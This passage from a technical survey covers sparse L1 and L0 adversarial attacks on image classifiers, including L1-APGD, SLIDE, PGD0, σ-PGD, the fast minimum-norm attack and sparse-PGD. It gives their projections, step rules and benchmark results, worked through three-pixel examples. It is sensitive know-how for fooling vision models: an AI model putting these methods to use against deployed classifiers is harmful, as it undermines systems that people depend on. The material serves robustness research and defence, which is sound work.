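| Clip, then project | (0, 0.7, 0.5) | 1.2 | 3.35 |
| Exact projection | (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) | 1.2 | 3.60 |

The L1 projection subtracts 0.4 from every change to bring the total down from 2.4 to 1.2. Clipping then cuts the change in pixel 1 from 0.4 to 0.2, which leaves 0.2 of the budget unused. Clipping first uses the whole budget, but it returns pixel 1 to its original value and ends up further from v than the exact answer.

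To find the exact answer, let r_i be the room that value i has in the direction of v_i, and let d_i be the size of the change that the projection keeps. The projection minimizes

½ Σ(|v_i| − d_i)² subject to Σ d_i ≤ ε and 0 ≤ d_i ≤ r_i

Attaching a price λ to each unit of total change separates this into one small problem per colour value, the same one that EAD solves by soft thresholding and clipping. The solution is

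d_i = min( max(|v_i| − λ, 0), r_i )

Unlike in EAD, the budget determines the threshold λ. If clipping v to the valid range already brings the total change within ε, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes the total change exactly ε after clipping, whereas SLIDE chooses λ before clipping.

Croce and Hein find λ by sorting. As λ rises, the total falls in straight segments, which meet where a value reaches zero (λ = |v_i|) or starts to drop below its limit (λ = |v_i| − r_i). Their algorithm sorts these points and works upwards from λ = 0 until the total falls below ε, which identifies the segment containing the answer. In the example, the total is 1.8 at λ = 0. Until λ reaches 0.6, pixel 1 stays at its limit of 0.2 and each of the other two pixels falls by as much as λ rises, so the total reaches 1.2 at λ = 0.3. For n colour values, the running time grows as n log n, the same as for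 the ordinary L1 projection.

Croce and Hein prove that projecting onto the L1 ball and then clipping to the valid image range never gives a larger total change than the exact projection, and usually gives a smaller one if the L1 projection leaves that range. In their simulations on random images, when a step changed fewer than 50 values, projecting and then clipping usually ended well inside the L1 budget, while the exact projection stayed at the limit. SLIDE changes 31 values per step, so it has difficulty reaching parts of the allowed set. Switching to the exact projection improved SLIDE slightly and their own attack more.

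### How L1-APGD sets its steps

Their attack, L1-APGD, is a version of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own settings during a run. It combines the exact projection with a step like SLIDE's, which changes the values with the largest gradients by equal amounts. L1-APGD varies both the number of values it changes and the step size.

The attack starts by changing 20% of all values at each step, which is 614 on CIFAR-10. Changing about 24 values per step, as the theory suggests, would explore too slowly when an attack has only 100 iterations. Every 4% of the run, the attack resets the number to two-thirds of the number of values changed in the highest-loss image so far. If that image has 300 changed values, the next steps change 200 each. Croce and Hein found that the number had fallen to around 2ε on average near the end of a run, although the attack doesn't require this.

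The step size starts at ε, the whole budget. If the number of values per step has fallen by more than 5% since the last checkpoint, the attack restores the step size to ε and continues from the best image. Otherwise, it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10, on the assumption that the steps are too large to make progress. Six reductions in a row reach the minimum.

Another version uses a budget of 3ε for the first 30% of its iterations and 2ε for the next 30%, projecting onto the smaller set each time the budget shrinks. The perturbations with the highest loss probably lie on edges and corners of the allowed set, which take many steps to find. These points are well inside a larger L1 ball, where the attack can move towards them freely. Croce and Hein use this version in all their comparisons.

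### Results against other L1 attacks

They tested the attacks on 12 defended CIFAR-10 networks with 1,000 images, allowing 100 iterations and a total change of up to 12. EAD ran nine times as many iterations because it searches for the constant c. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for five of the networks, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Network trained against | No attack | EAD | SLIDE | Brendel–Bethge | FAB | L1-APGD |
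|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 attacks, using L1-APGD | 87.1 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 62.4 | 67.5 | 61.3 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ attacks | 82.1 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 54.6 | 49.7 |
| L2 attacks | 89.1 | 37.7 | 32.3 | 35.2 | 37.0 | 27.1 |
| L∞ attacks | 88.7 | 14.5 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 20.9 | 8.0 |
| L∞ attacks, with gradient masking | 79.4 | 44.9 | 33.3 | 72.6 | 78.9 | 41.4 |

L1-APGD was the strongest gradient attack on every network except the one with heavy gradient masking. It beat the runner-up by 0.5 to 1.4 points on the four networks whose training included L1 attacks, and by 3.8 to 5.3 points on the seven others without heavy masking.

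SLIDE changes a fixed share of the values at each step, which weakens it. Croce and Hein tried five settings from 0.1% to 10%, and the default of 1% was best on only eight of the 12 networks. A poor choice can make the attack much weaker. On the L∞-trained network in the fourth row, changing 10% of the values left accuracy at 59.4%, compared with 14.2% at the default. Even with the best setting for each network, SLIDE was weaker than L1-APGD on 11 of the 12.

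The Brendel–Bethge attack nearly matches L1-APGD when it has more time. Croce and Hein compared ten runs of it per image with ten runs of L1-APGD, half of which used a targeted loss based on differences between logits. On every network except the one with gradient masking, the two attacks were within 2.2 points of each other, and Brendel–Bethge was slightly ahead on the network trained with L1-APGD.

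L1-APGD is much faster than EAD and Brendel–Bethge, and about as fast as SLIDE. For 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it took 27 seconds, compared with 25 for SLIDE, 105 for EAD and 149 for Brendel–Bethge. On ImageNet, it took 254 seconds, compared with 3,612 for Brendel–Bethge.

No gradient attack worked well against the masked network. The Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the loss, reduced the network's accuracy to 20.2%. Croce and Hein therefore included it in the L1 version of AutoAttack, along with FAB and two runs of L1-APGD, one for each of its losses. Together, the four attacks reduced the network's accuracy to 16.9%.

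### When a network learns to resist only one kind of step

The choice of step also affects adversarial training. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network with ten-step SLIDE attacks. After about 4,000 training iterations, its accuracy against L1-APGD fell to nearly zero, but it still resisted SLIDE, so testing with SLIDE alone would have made it look robust.

Changing 5% of the values at each step prevented the collapse, but the final network had only about 50% accuracy under attack. A network trained with L1-APGD had 59.7% accuracy against the worst of several attacks. Tramèr and Boneh had the same problem earlier and solved it by choosing the share of values at random for each attack, from 0.5% to 20%, and doubling the number of steps to 20.

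Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's perturbations all have a similar sparsity, and that the network therefore learns to resist only that kind. Varying the sparsity helped in both papers, which fits this hypothesis, but Tramèr and Boneh also changed the number of steps, which may have contributed to their improvement.

### Does an L1 limit mean few pixels?

An L1 limit does not restrict how many pixels change. A budget of 12 is enough to change all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.0039 each, about one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Any sparsity has to come from the attack, which mainly changes the values with the largest gradients.

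Shirian and colleagues tested how much the attacks depend on that concentration by capping the change to each colour value. The cap changes the exact projection only slightly, by making r_i the smaller of the cap and the room that the value has. They ran L1-APGD, SLIDE and the fast minimum-norm attack, which adapts its budget as it runs, against two standard networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 labels) and ImageNet. They allowed a total change of up to 4 on the CIFAR images and 20 on ImageNet.

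For each of the 18 settings, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. The table gives these caps on a scale from 0 to 255, where 255 means no cap.

| Collection and network | L1-APGD | SLIDE | Fast minimum-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
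| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

No setting needed a cap above 32. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success and nearly tripled their effective support, which is roughly the number of values changed. The median peak change fell by 80%. The selection rule guarantees that attacks keep at least 95% of their success, so the 97% is less informative than the caps themselves. With a cap of 4/255, for example, an attack on ImageNet has to change at least 1,275 colour values, or 425 pixels, to use an L1 budget of 20. Under that cap, L1-APGD still fooled ResNet-50 on 85% of the images, down from 89% without it.

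Capped attacks might have looked less concentrated only because they used less of the budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped perturbation and ran the uncapped attack on the same image with the same total change. For L1-APGD on ResNet-50, removing the cap raised the median peak change from 0.016 to 0.457 and reduced the effective support from 1,770 to 215. The uncapped attack succeeded on 97% of these images, so for most of them both a concentrated and a spread-out perturbation of the same L1 norm worked.

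Some of the comparisons make the capped attacks look better than they are. Any capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so a perfect attack could never do better with a cap. Yet L1-APGD fooled the ViT network on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped search missed many successful perturbations. With a cap of 4/255, the attack succeeded on 67.3% of images, which the paper reports as 106% of the uncapped rate but which is only 85% of the rate at 32/255. On ResNet-50, a cap of 64/255 gave L1-APGD an advantage of 4 points after one run but only 2 after five. The SLIDE results are also harder to compare because the uncapped runs used SLIDE's original projection and the capped runs used the exact one.

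Adversarially trained networks gave more varied results. On Croce and Hein's L1-trained network, L1-APGD kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255. On a network trained against three kinds of limit, L1-APGD and SLIDE both needed a cap of 64/255. On two networks trained against L∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, L1-APGD did not keep 95% of its success at any tested cap. This makes sense because those networks were trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image, and a tight cap allows only such changes.

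SLIDE kept its success on the ImageNet network with a cap of 4/255, but it fooled that network on only 6% of images to begin with, or about 44. Success rates were also low, at 8% to 13%, on the two networks whose training included L1 attacks, so these comparisons rest on a small part of each test set.

### Why the cap has to apply during the search

Clipping a finished perturbation to the cap works much worse than searching within the cap. Shirian and colleagues compared the two on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16/255.

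| | Clip afterwards | Cap during the search |
|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| Fast minimum-norm attack | 3.8% | 91.9% |

The three-pixel example shows where the difference comes from. The smallest L1 perturbation that succeeds without a cap is (0.2, 1, 0.56). With a cap of 0.8, clipping reduces pixel 2 to 0.8 and leaves a margin of 0.6, so the attack fails. A search within the cap compensates by raising pixel 3 from 0.56 to 0.8. The resulting perturbation, (0.2, 0.8, 0.8), succeeds with a total change of 1.80, compared with 1.76 without the cap.

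Clipping probably weakens the fast minimum-norm attack more than L1-APGD because the fast minimum-norm attack stops close to the decision boundary, where even a slightly smaller perturbation can restore the correct label. L1-APGD keeps raising the loss after the label changes, so some of its perturbations are far enough past the boundary to still work after clipping.

### Sparsity between L1 and L2

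If a smaller exponent in the norm always gave sparser perturbations, L1 would be the best choice between L1 and L2. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with the general norm

‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p)

for values of p from 1 to 2. They attacked nine network architectures on four image collections. For each combination and each p, they set the budget so that the attack cut accuracy to a third of its original level, which makes the perturbations comparable in effect.

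For p = 1 they used L1-APGD. For larger p they used Auto-Frank-Wolfe, which Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, had developed for a different purpose, to show people which changes to an image would alter a classifier's decision. At each iteration it finds the best perturbation for a linear model of the loss, within both the budget and the box. That perturbation changes colour value i by

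min( r_i, (|w_i|/(pμ))^(1/(p−1)) )

where μ is a constant that makes the total fit the budget. At p = 2, the exponent is 1, so the changes are proportional to the weights up to each value's limit. At p = 1.01, the exponent is 100. A value with 95% of another's weight then gets only 0.6% as much change, unless the larger change has hit its limit. The step is therefore almost as concentrated as the L1 step.

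L1-APGD's perturbations were less sparse by L0 count than those of Auto-Frank-Wolfe at p = 1.01 on most of the networks, with or without adversarial training. Duhme and colleagues conclude that sparsity depends on the optimization algorithm as well as the norm. L1-APGD's early steps, which change a fifth of all values, may leave small changes that the later steps never remove, and these add as much to the L0 count as large changes do. Rounding also affects the L0 count in this comparison, because the formula for p = 1.01 gives almost every value a tiny non-zero change, and 32-bit arithmetic loses many of these changes.

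Duhme and colleagues also measured sparsity with the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, which take the size of each change into account. Averaged over networks and datasets, both peaked near p = 1.3 instead of rising steadily towards p = 1. The paper contradicts itself on whether L1-APGD or Auto-Frank-Wolfe is sparser by these measures, so the L0 result is more reliable.

A small L1 norm and a small number of changed pixels are different goals, as the study's results on vision transformers show most clearly. Attacks with p close to 1 changed a large share of the image on these networks, and almost all of it when the networks had been adversarially trained.

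## Projecting onto a pixel budget: PGD0 and the fast minimum-norm attack

Projected gradient descent can guarantee sparsity by limiting the number of changed pixels to a budget k instead of limiting the total change. After each gradient step, the attack keeps the changes at k pixels at most and restores the others. This projection is exact and takes little compute, but the attack can get stuck on the wrong pixels.

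### Why the allowed set is not convex

Each choice of k pixels to change gives a convex set of allowed images. The union of these sets is not convex, because the average of two images from different sets can differ from the original image in up to 2k pixels.

In the three-pixel example with k = 2, the perturbation (0.2, 1, 0) lowers the margin by 3.8, and (0, 1, 1) lowers it by 5.5, more than the 5.2 needed. The margin falls steadily along the straight line from the first perturbation to the second, but every point in between, such as the midpoint (0.1, 1, 0.5), changes three pixels and exceeds the budget. To stay within the budget, an attack has to restore pixel 1 before it starts raising pixel 3. Restoring pixel 1 raises the margin from 1.4 to 2.2, so an attack that takes only small steps that lower the margin never reaches the second perturbation from the first.

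### The exact projection

Let v_i be the difference from the original image at pixel i after a gradient step, and let c_i be that difference after clipping the pixel to the valid range. For a colour pixel, each is a list of three numbers. The projection gives the valid image with at most k changed pixels that is closest to the result of the gradient step.

Suppose the changed pixels form the set S. Each pixel in S can then be handled separately, and its best valid change is c_i. All other pixels have a change of zero. The squared distance from the proposed image is

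Σ_{i∉S} ‖v_i‖² + Σ_{i∈S} ‖v_i − c_i‖² = Σ_i ‖v_i‖² − Σ_{i∈S} φ_i

where φ_i = ‖v_i‖² − ‖v_i − c_i‖²

The score φ_i is the squared distance saved by giving pixel i its clipped change instead of zero. The sum of ‖v_i‖² over all pixels is the same for every S, so the best S contains the k pixels with the highest scores. The projection takes one clipping operation and one sort.

Croce and Hein derived this rule for images in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which also introduced CornerSearch. Lu and Zhang had already proved a more general result in *Sparse Approximation via Penalty Decomposition Methods* (2012). It applies when the objective is a sum of separate terms, one for each variable, and every variable is allowed to be zero. The best solution with at most k non-zero variables then comes from optimizing each variable separately, keeping the k whose optimal values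 reduce the objective most compared with zero, and setting the rest to zero.

The L1 projection shrinks all the changes, but the L0 projection leaves the changes it keeps at full size, apart from clipping. The L0 projection can also have more than one answer. Beck and Eldar (2012), in *Sparsity Constrained Nonlinear Optimization*, give the example of keeping two entries of (2, 1, 1), where (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are equally close. Near such a tie, a tiny difference in the gradient determines which pixel the attack restores to its original value.

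For a single colour value with room r and proposed change v, the score is v² if the change fits and r(2|v| − r) if it doesn't. The second formula keeps rising with |v| even though the value cannot move further, so a pixel with very little room can outrank one that could contribute much more.

### How PGD0 works

PGD0 is Croce and Hein's version of projected gradient descent with this projection. For a given k, it works as follows:

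1. Start from the original image or, for a restart, from a random point.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and divide it by its L1 norm.
3. Add η times the result to the current image.
4. Clip every pixel, compute the scores, keep the k best pixels and restore the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations.

Dividing the gradient by its L1 norm makes the colour values move by η in total, whatever the gradient's size. When Croce and Hein used PGD0 for adversarial training, they set η to 30,000/255, or about 118, which is a large step for an attack. Each step moves the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by an average of 0.038, and a value with ten times the average gradient moves by 0.38.

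### Why small steps can get stuck

The three-pixel example shows why the attack needs large steps. The example's margin is linear, so every gradient step is a multiple of the weights w = (4, 3, 2.5). The table compares the first iteration for two step sizes.

| | Room | Change proposed by 0.1·w | Score | Change proposed by 0.3·w | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
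| Pixel 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Pixel 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

With steps of 0.1·w, the projection keeps pixels 1 and 2 and resets pixel 3 to zero. In the next iteration, the step again changes pixel 3 by 0.25, which gives it a score of 0.06. The step moves pixel 1 from 0.2 to 0.6 before projection, which gives it a score of 0.20. The projection resets pixel 3 every time, so its change never accumulates. After four steps the attack reaches (0.2, 1, 0), where it stays with a margin of 1.4.

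With steps of 0.3·w, pixels 2 and 3 have the highest scores on the first step, and the projection gives (0, 0.9, 0.75). This lowers the margin by only 4.6, but the second step reaches (0, 1, 1) and succeeds. The larger step helps because pixel 3's score grows with the square of the step size until the pixel reaches its limit, while pixel 1 is already at its limit, so its score grows only linearly.

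From the original image, any step larger than about 0.228·w selects the right pair. Escaping from (0.2, 1, 0) requires a step larger than about 0.279·w. For step sizes in between, success depends on the starting point, which is one reason to restart from random points.

The result also depends on how the attack enforces the box. If it kept the two largest proposed changes and then clipped them, it would choose pixel 1 over pixel 3 at every step size and never succeed. If it clipped first and then kept the two largest changes, it would succeed even with steps of 0.1·w. The exact projection finds the nearest allowed image, which isn't necessarily the one that lowers the margin most.

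Beck and Eldar's theory explains the dependence on step size. Over a convex set, whether a point is a fixed point of projected gradient descent does not depend on the step size. Under a limit on non-zero entries, it does. Without a box, a perturbation with k changed entries is a fixed point if the slope is zero at all of them and, for every unchanged entry j,

η·|g_j| ≤ the smallest change among the k entries

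where g_j is the slope at entry j and η is the step size. An unchanged entry has only one step in which to overtake an entry whose change may have built up over many steps. The smaller the step, the more points meet this condition. Textbooks now present the same idea under the name L-stationarity, where L is one over the step size. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) introduces it because the usual conditions for convex problems do not generally apply here.

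Beck and Eldar illustrate the problem with a convex quadratic function of two variables, only one of which may be non-zero. The function's value is about −5.06 at the best allowed point and −0.08 at the only other candidate. Steps shorter than 1/48.4 are guaranteed never to increase the function. With steps between 1/196 and 1/48.4, the method always reaches the best point. With steps of 1/196 or shorter, it may stop at the worse point, and it does so from more starting points at 1/500 than at 1/250.

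These guarantees require a gradient that changes at a limited rate. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no step size is provably safe. An attacker has to choose steps large enough to bring in new pixels but small enough for the gradient to remain informative.

Testing swaps directly is a more reliable way to escape. Beck and Eldar's greedy sparse-simplex method tries replacing each non-zero entry with each of the others and picks the replacement that lowers the objective most. In the three-pixel example, replacing pixel 1 with pixel 3 solves the problem at once. But a CIFAR-10 image with 20 changed pixels has 20,080 possible swaps, and each would need at least one pass through the network. Sparse-PGD needs less computation. The *SparsePGD Poster* describes how it separates the colour changes from a continuous mask that determines which pixels to use.

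### Results in 2019

Croce and Hein first tested PGD0 on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they used for CornerSearch, with 1,000 images, 20 iterations and 10 restarts. They ran it separately for ten pixel budgets between 1 and 20. On MNIST, PGD0 was the strongest attack in the comparison for budgets of four pixels or more. On CIFAR-10, it beat SparseFool and did almost as well as CornerSearch.

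PGD0 was also fast, taking 0.06 seconds per image on MNIST and 0.19 seconds on CIFAR-10 for a single pixel budget, a small fraction of CornerSearch's time. The comparison with SparseFool is less clear because a single SparseFool run covers all budgets. Running PGD0 at ten budgets on CIFAR-10 would take about 1.9 seconds per image, while SparseFool took 1.0.

PGD0 did worse on larger images. Croce and Hein attacked 89 images from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, and allowed changes to at most 100 of each image's 50,176 pixels. PGD0 succeeded on 39.3% of the images, SparseFool on 49.4% and CornerSearch on 64.0%. The step rule may be partly responsible. These images have 49 times as many colour values as CIFAR-10 images, so the same η would move each value only a 49th as far on average, and small steps make it harder to replace badly chosen pixels.

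Croce and Hein also used PGD0 to train networks, then attacked them with several methods. The attacks could change up to 15 pixels on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 500 images. The Pointwise Attack and CornerSearch use no gradients.

| Network | SparseFool | Pointwise Attack | PGD0 | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 41.2 | 25.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
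| MNIST, trained against L∞ attacks | 96.0 | 1.6 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 attacks | 85.0 | 73.0 | 34.0 | 55.4 |
| MNIST, trained against PGD0 | 63.6 | 55.8 | 74.6 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 57.0 | 15.2 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 57.6 | 28.6 | 22.6 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 60.6 | 37.6 | 25.4 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against PGD0 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 54.8 | 46.0 |

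PGD0 was the best of the four attacks on two of the MNIST networks and second to CornerSearch on every CIFAR-10 network. It did worst on the L∞-trained MNIST network from Madry and colleagues, where accuracy was 60% under PGD0 and zero under CornerSearch. That network's uninformative gradients had also hindered SparseFool and SLIDE.

PGD0 was also the weakest of the four attacks on the MNIST network trained against it. The network's robust accuracy was 74.6% under PGD0 but 39.8% under CornerSearch. The network had probably learned to resist the perturbations that PGD0 produces. Croce and Hein later saw a similar effect when they trained a network with SLIDE.

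Training against PGD0 still improved robustness on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under CornerSearch, the strongest attack on that dataset, rose from 2.2% to 46.0%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.4% to 82.3%.

### Hiding the changes

A pixel budget allows any colour at the chosen pixels, so the changes are often easy to see. Croce and Hein's σ-PGD keeps the budget but also limits each change according to the local variation in the image. For every colour value, it computes the standard deviation over the pixel and its two immediate neighbours, once horizontally and once vertically. It then takes the square root of the smaller result, σ_ij, and allows only images of the form

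y_ij = (1 + λ_i·σ_ij)·x_ij, with −κ ≤ λ_i ≤ κ

Here i is the pixel, j is the colour channel and κ sets the strength of the attack. If the smaller standard deviation is 0.09, σ_ij is 0.3. With κ = 0.4, a colour value of 0.5 can change by at most 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06.

Using the smaller of the two standard deviations keeps the attack from altering plain areas and straight edges. Along a vertical edge, colours differ from left to right but not from top to bottom, so σ_ij is zero and the attack cannot change the pixel. All three channels also share one λ_i, so the attack mostly makes a pixel lighter or darker instead of giving it a new colour.

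The projection needs only one change. For each pixel, the attack uses a simple least-squares formula to find the λ_i that brings y_ij closest to the proposed colours, then clips it to the allowed range. It scores each pixel by how much this reduces the squared distance to the proposed colours and keeps the top k, as before.

These limits make the attack much harder. σ-PGD reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 27.6% by changing 100 pixels with κ = 0.4, while PGD0, without the limits, reduced it to 7.0% by changing only 10. σ-PGD was stronger than a version of CornerSearch with the same local limits, which left accuracy at 52.4%.

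However, the perturbations from σ-PGD were easier to see. The attack always uses its full budget, and it sometimes pushes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which creates visible contrast. Croce and Hein could make the changes less visible by lowering κ, but the attack then succeeded less often.

### Changing the budget during the attack

PGD0 needs a separate run for each pixel budget. The fast minimum-norm attack, or FMN, which Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, adjusts the budget as it runs and looks for the smallest one that works. Each iteration has four steps:

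1. Check whether the current image fools the classifier. If it does, and its perturbation is the smallest so far, save it.
2. Reduce the budget ε after a success and increase it after a failure.
3. Scale the gradient to a fixed L2 length and take a step of size α that lowers the margin.
4. Project the perturbation onto the set with norm at most ε, then clip the image to the valid range.

The attack multiplies the budget by 1 − γ or 1 + γ. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) gives 0.05 as the starting value of γ. Both γ and α shrink during the run, so the attack explores widely at first and then settles near the decision boundary. Unlike the Brendel–Bethge attack, it does not need to start from a misclassified image.

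The L1 version needs a sensible budget before it has found any successful image. It uses a linear estimate,

ε = ‖δ‖₁ + m/‖w‖_∞

where δ is the current perturbation, m is the remaining margin and ‖w‖_∞ is the largest weight. In the three-pixel example, the first estimate is 5.2/4 = 1.3. This is too low, because the smallest successful L1 norm is 1.76. The estimate assumes that pixel 1 can provide the whole change, although it has room for only 0.2. FMN recalculates the estimate after each failure, so the error costs it some iterations but does not stop it.

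The L0 version of the fast minimum-norm attack counts changed colour values, keeping the ε largest changes and setting the others to zero. Because the budget ε must be a whole number, each adjustment changes it by at least one.

A changing budget can also let the attack move away from a bad choice of pixels. The next table shows the L0 version on the three-pixel example. For simplicity, the step size stays at 0.1·w, where PGD0 got stuck. The budget starts at one, but the unchanged image does not fool the classifier, so the budget rises to two for the first step.

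| Budget | Perturbation | Drop in margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.2, 0.3, 0) | 1.7 | fails |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.25) | 3.2 | fails |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) | 4.8 | fails |
| 3 | (0.2, 1, 0.75) | 5.7 | succeeds |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 5.5 | succeeds |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 3.0 | fails |

While the budget is three, pixel 3 can build up a change over several steps. When the budget returns to two, pixel 3 has a larger change than pixel 1, so the projection drops pixel 1 and keeps pixel 3.

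This doesn't always work, because FMN removes the smallest changes when the budget shrinks, and on a real network a small change can matter more than a large one. An attack stuck on 30 poorly chosen values may also need several more at once to find a better set, but the budget grows by only one or a few at a time.

### How FMN compares with other attacks

Pintor and colleagues reported that FMN found smaller L0 and L1 perturbations than earlier attacks and took less time. The AttackBench comparison by Cinà and colleagues broadly supports this for L0, though Pintor also worked on that benchmark, so it is not fully independent.

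FMN came second among the L0 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, behind σ-zero, which uses a smooth version of the L0 count. On CIFAR-10, σ-zero scored 98.4%, FMN 85.3% and PGD0 66.7%. On ImageNet, PGD0 scored 39.2%. FMN was also faster than PGD0, taking 279 seconds instead of 545 on CIFAR-10 and 359 instead of 1,680 on ImageNet. However, FMN failed on 1.3% of the CIFAR-10 images, while PGD0 succeeded on all of them.

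The test puts PGD0 at a disadvantage. AttackBench searches for the smallest budget at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds, so PGD0 has to divide its 2,000 passes among several budgets. The benchmark also appears to count changed colour values, whereas PGD0 limits changed pixels, so changing all three colour values of a pixel uses no more of its budget than changing one.

FMN's L1 version did less well. It came third on CIFAR-10, behind L1-APGD, but took 276 seconds compared with L1-APGD's 892. On ImageNet, it was not among the top five.

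Cinà and colleagues found that most of the leading attacks normalize the gradient, so that its size does not determine the length of the step, and reduce the step size during the run. FMN does both. PGD0, as originally published, normalizes the gradient but keeps the step size fixed. No top-ranked attack in the benchmark used a fixed step size, but the attacks differ in too many other ways to tell how much this matters.

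The L0 version of FMN in the Foolbox library crashes with an out-of-bounds error during the projection, so the benchmark's L0 scores for FMN come from the original code and the AdvLib library.

### Tuning the settings automatically

FMN still depends on choices that its users rarely examine, such as the loss and the way the step size shrinks. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* uses an automatic search to choose the loss, the rule that turns gradients into updates, the step-size schedule, and their numerical settings. The search leaves the rule for growing and shrinking the budget unchanged.

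When its developers re-evaluated 12 robust networks, HO-FMN, a later version of this method, found smaller perturbations than the standard settings did. Those experiments limited the largest single change, so they do not show how much tuning would improve the L0 and L1 versions. The settings that HO-FMN does not tune may matter more for L0, because the growth of the budget determines how many new pixels can be added to the perturbation at once.

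## Choosing pixels with a continuous mask: sparse-PGD and related attacks

PGD0 stores one number for each colour value, the current change. When its projection drops a pixel, that number returns to zero and the attack has to start again on that pixel. Several later attacks avoid this by storing the perturbation as a product,

δ = p ⊙ m

Here p holds a proposed change for every colour value, m is a mask that switches changes on and off, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed this split to optimize the positions and sizes of the changes together. *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) used it with a mask whose entries can lie between 0 and 1. SAIF inspired sparse-PGD, or sPGD, an attack designed to work within a strict pixel budget and presented in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation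 of Robust Models* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2024).

### Separating where from how much

The split also means that the valid image range limits only p and the pixel budget limits only m, so a single projection doesn't have to satisfy both constraints.

It gives the attack a better way to compare pixels, too. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. The loss then rises with the mask entry of pixel i at the rate

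Σ_c g_ic·p_ic

where c runs over the pixel's colour channels. This estimates the gain from switching on the pixel's whole stored change, whereas PGD0 makes an unchanged pixel compete with whatever it can gain in one step.

In the three-pixel example, suppose every stored change is at its limit, so p = (0.2, 1, 1). Multiplying by the weights gives mask gradients of 0.8, 3 and 2.5. With a budget of two, the mask selects pixels 2 and 3 and the attack succeeds, whereas PGD0 with small steps got stuck on pixels 1 and 2.

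Limiting the sum of a soft mask also differs from limiting the L1 norm of the perturbation. If each stored change is at its limit, each mask entry equals the actual change divided by that limit, so the sum of the mask is the rescaled L1 norm that gave the two-pixel answer in this example.

This depends on the stored changes being good. Also, because the attack multiplies p by m, both gradients are zero if p and m both start at zero, and the attack never changes either one. sPGD avoids this by starting from random values, and Fan and colleagues avoid it by starting with every mask entry at 1.

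### How sparse-PGD works

A mask of zeros and ones can't change gradually, so sPGD gives each pixel a hidden score u_i, which can be any real number. The mask has one entry per pixel, shared by all three colours, so the budget k counts pixels. The attack runs as follows:

1. Draw the changes p and the scores u at random.
2. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 for the rest.
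3. Compute the cross-entropy loss at x + p ⊙ m and its gradient g.
4. Move the stored changes by α in the direction that raises the loss, and clip them so that x + p stays in the valid range.
5. Move the scores by β·d/‖d‖₂, where d_i = σ′(u_i)·Σ_c g_ic·p_ic.
6. Select the top k pixels again, and stop if the classifier now gives a wrong label.
7. If the selection has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, draw new scores at random but keep p. Return to step 3.

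In step 5, σ is the sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and σ′ is its slope. The top-k selection changes in jumps and has no useful derivative, so the attack leaves it out when computing the gradient and uses the sigmoid's slope instead. The sigmoid keeps the scores in the same order, so applying it doesn't change which pixels the attack selects, but its slope affects how fast the scores change. The slope is 0.25 at a score of 0 but only about 0.0003 at 8 or −8, so a score far from zero almost stops changing.

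Zhong and colleagues set α to 0.25 and β to a quarter of the square root of the number of pixels, so β is 8 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.43 in the three-pixel example. The table shows how the scores in that example change when the mask starts on the wrong pair and all stored changes are at their limits.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1 and 2 |
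| After 1 update | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 1 and 2 |
| After 2 updates | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.58 | 1 and 2 |
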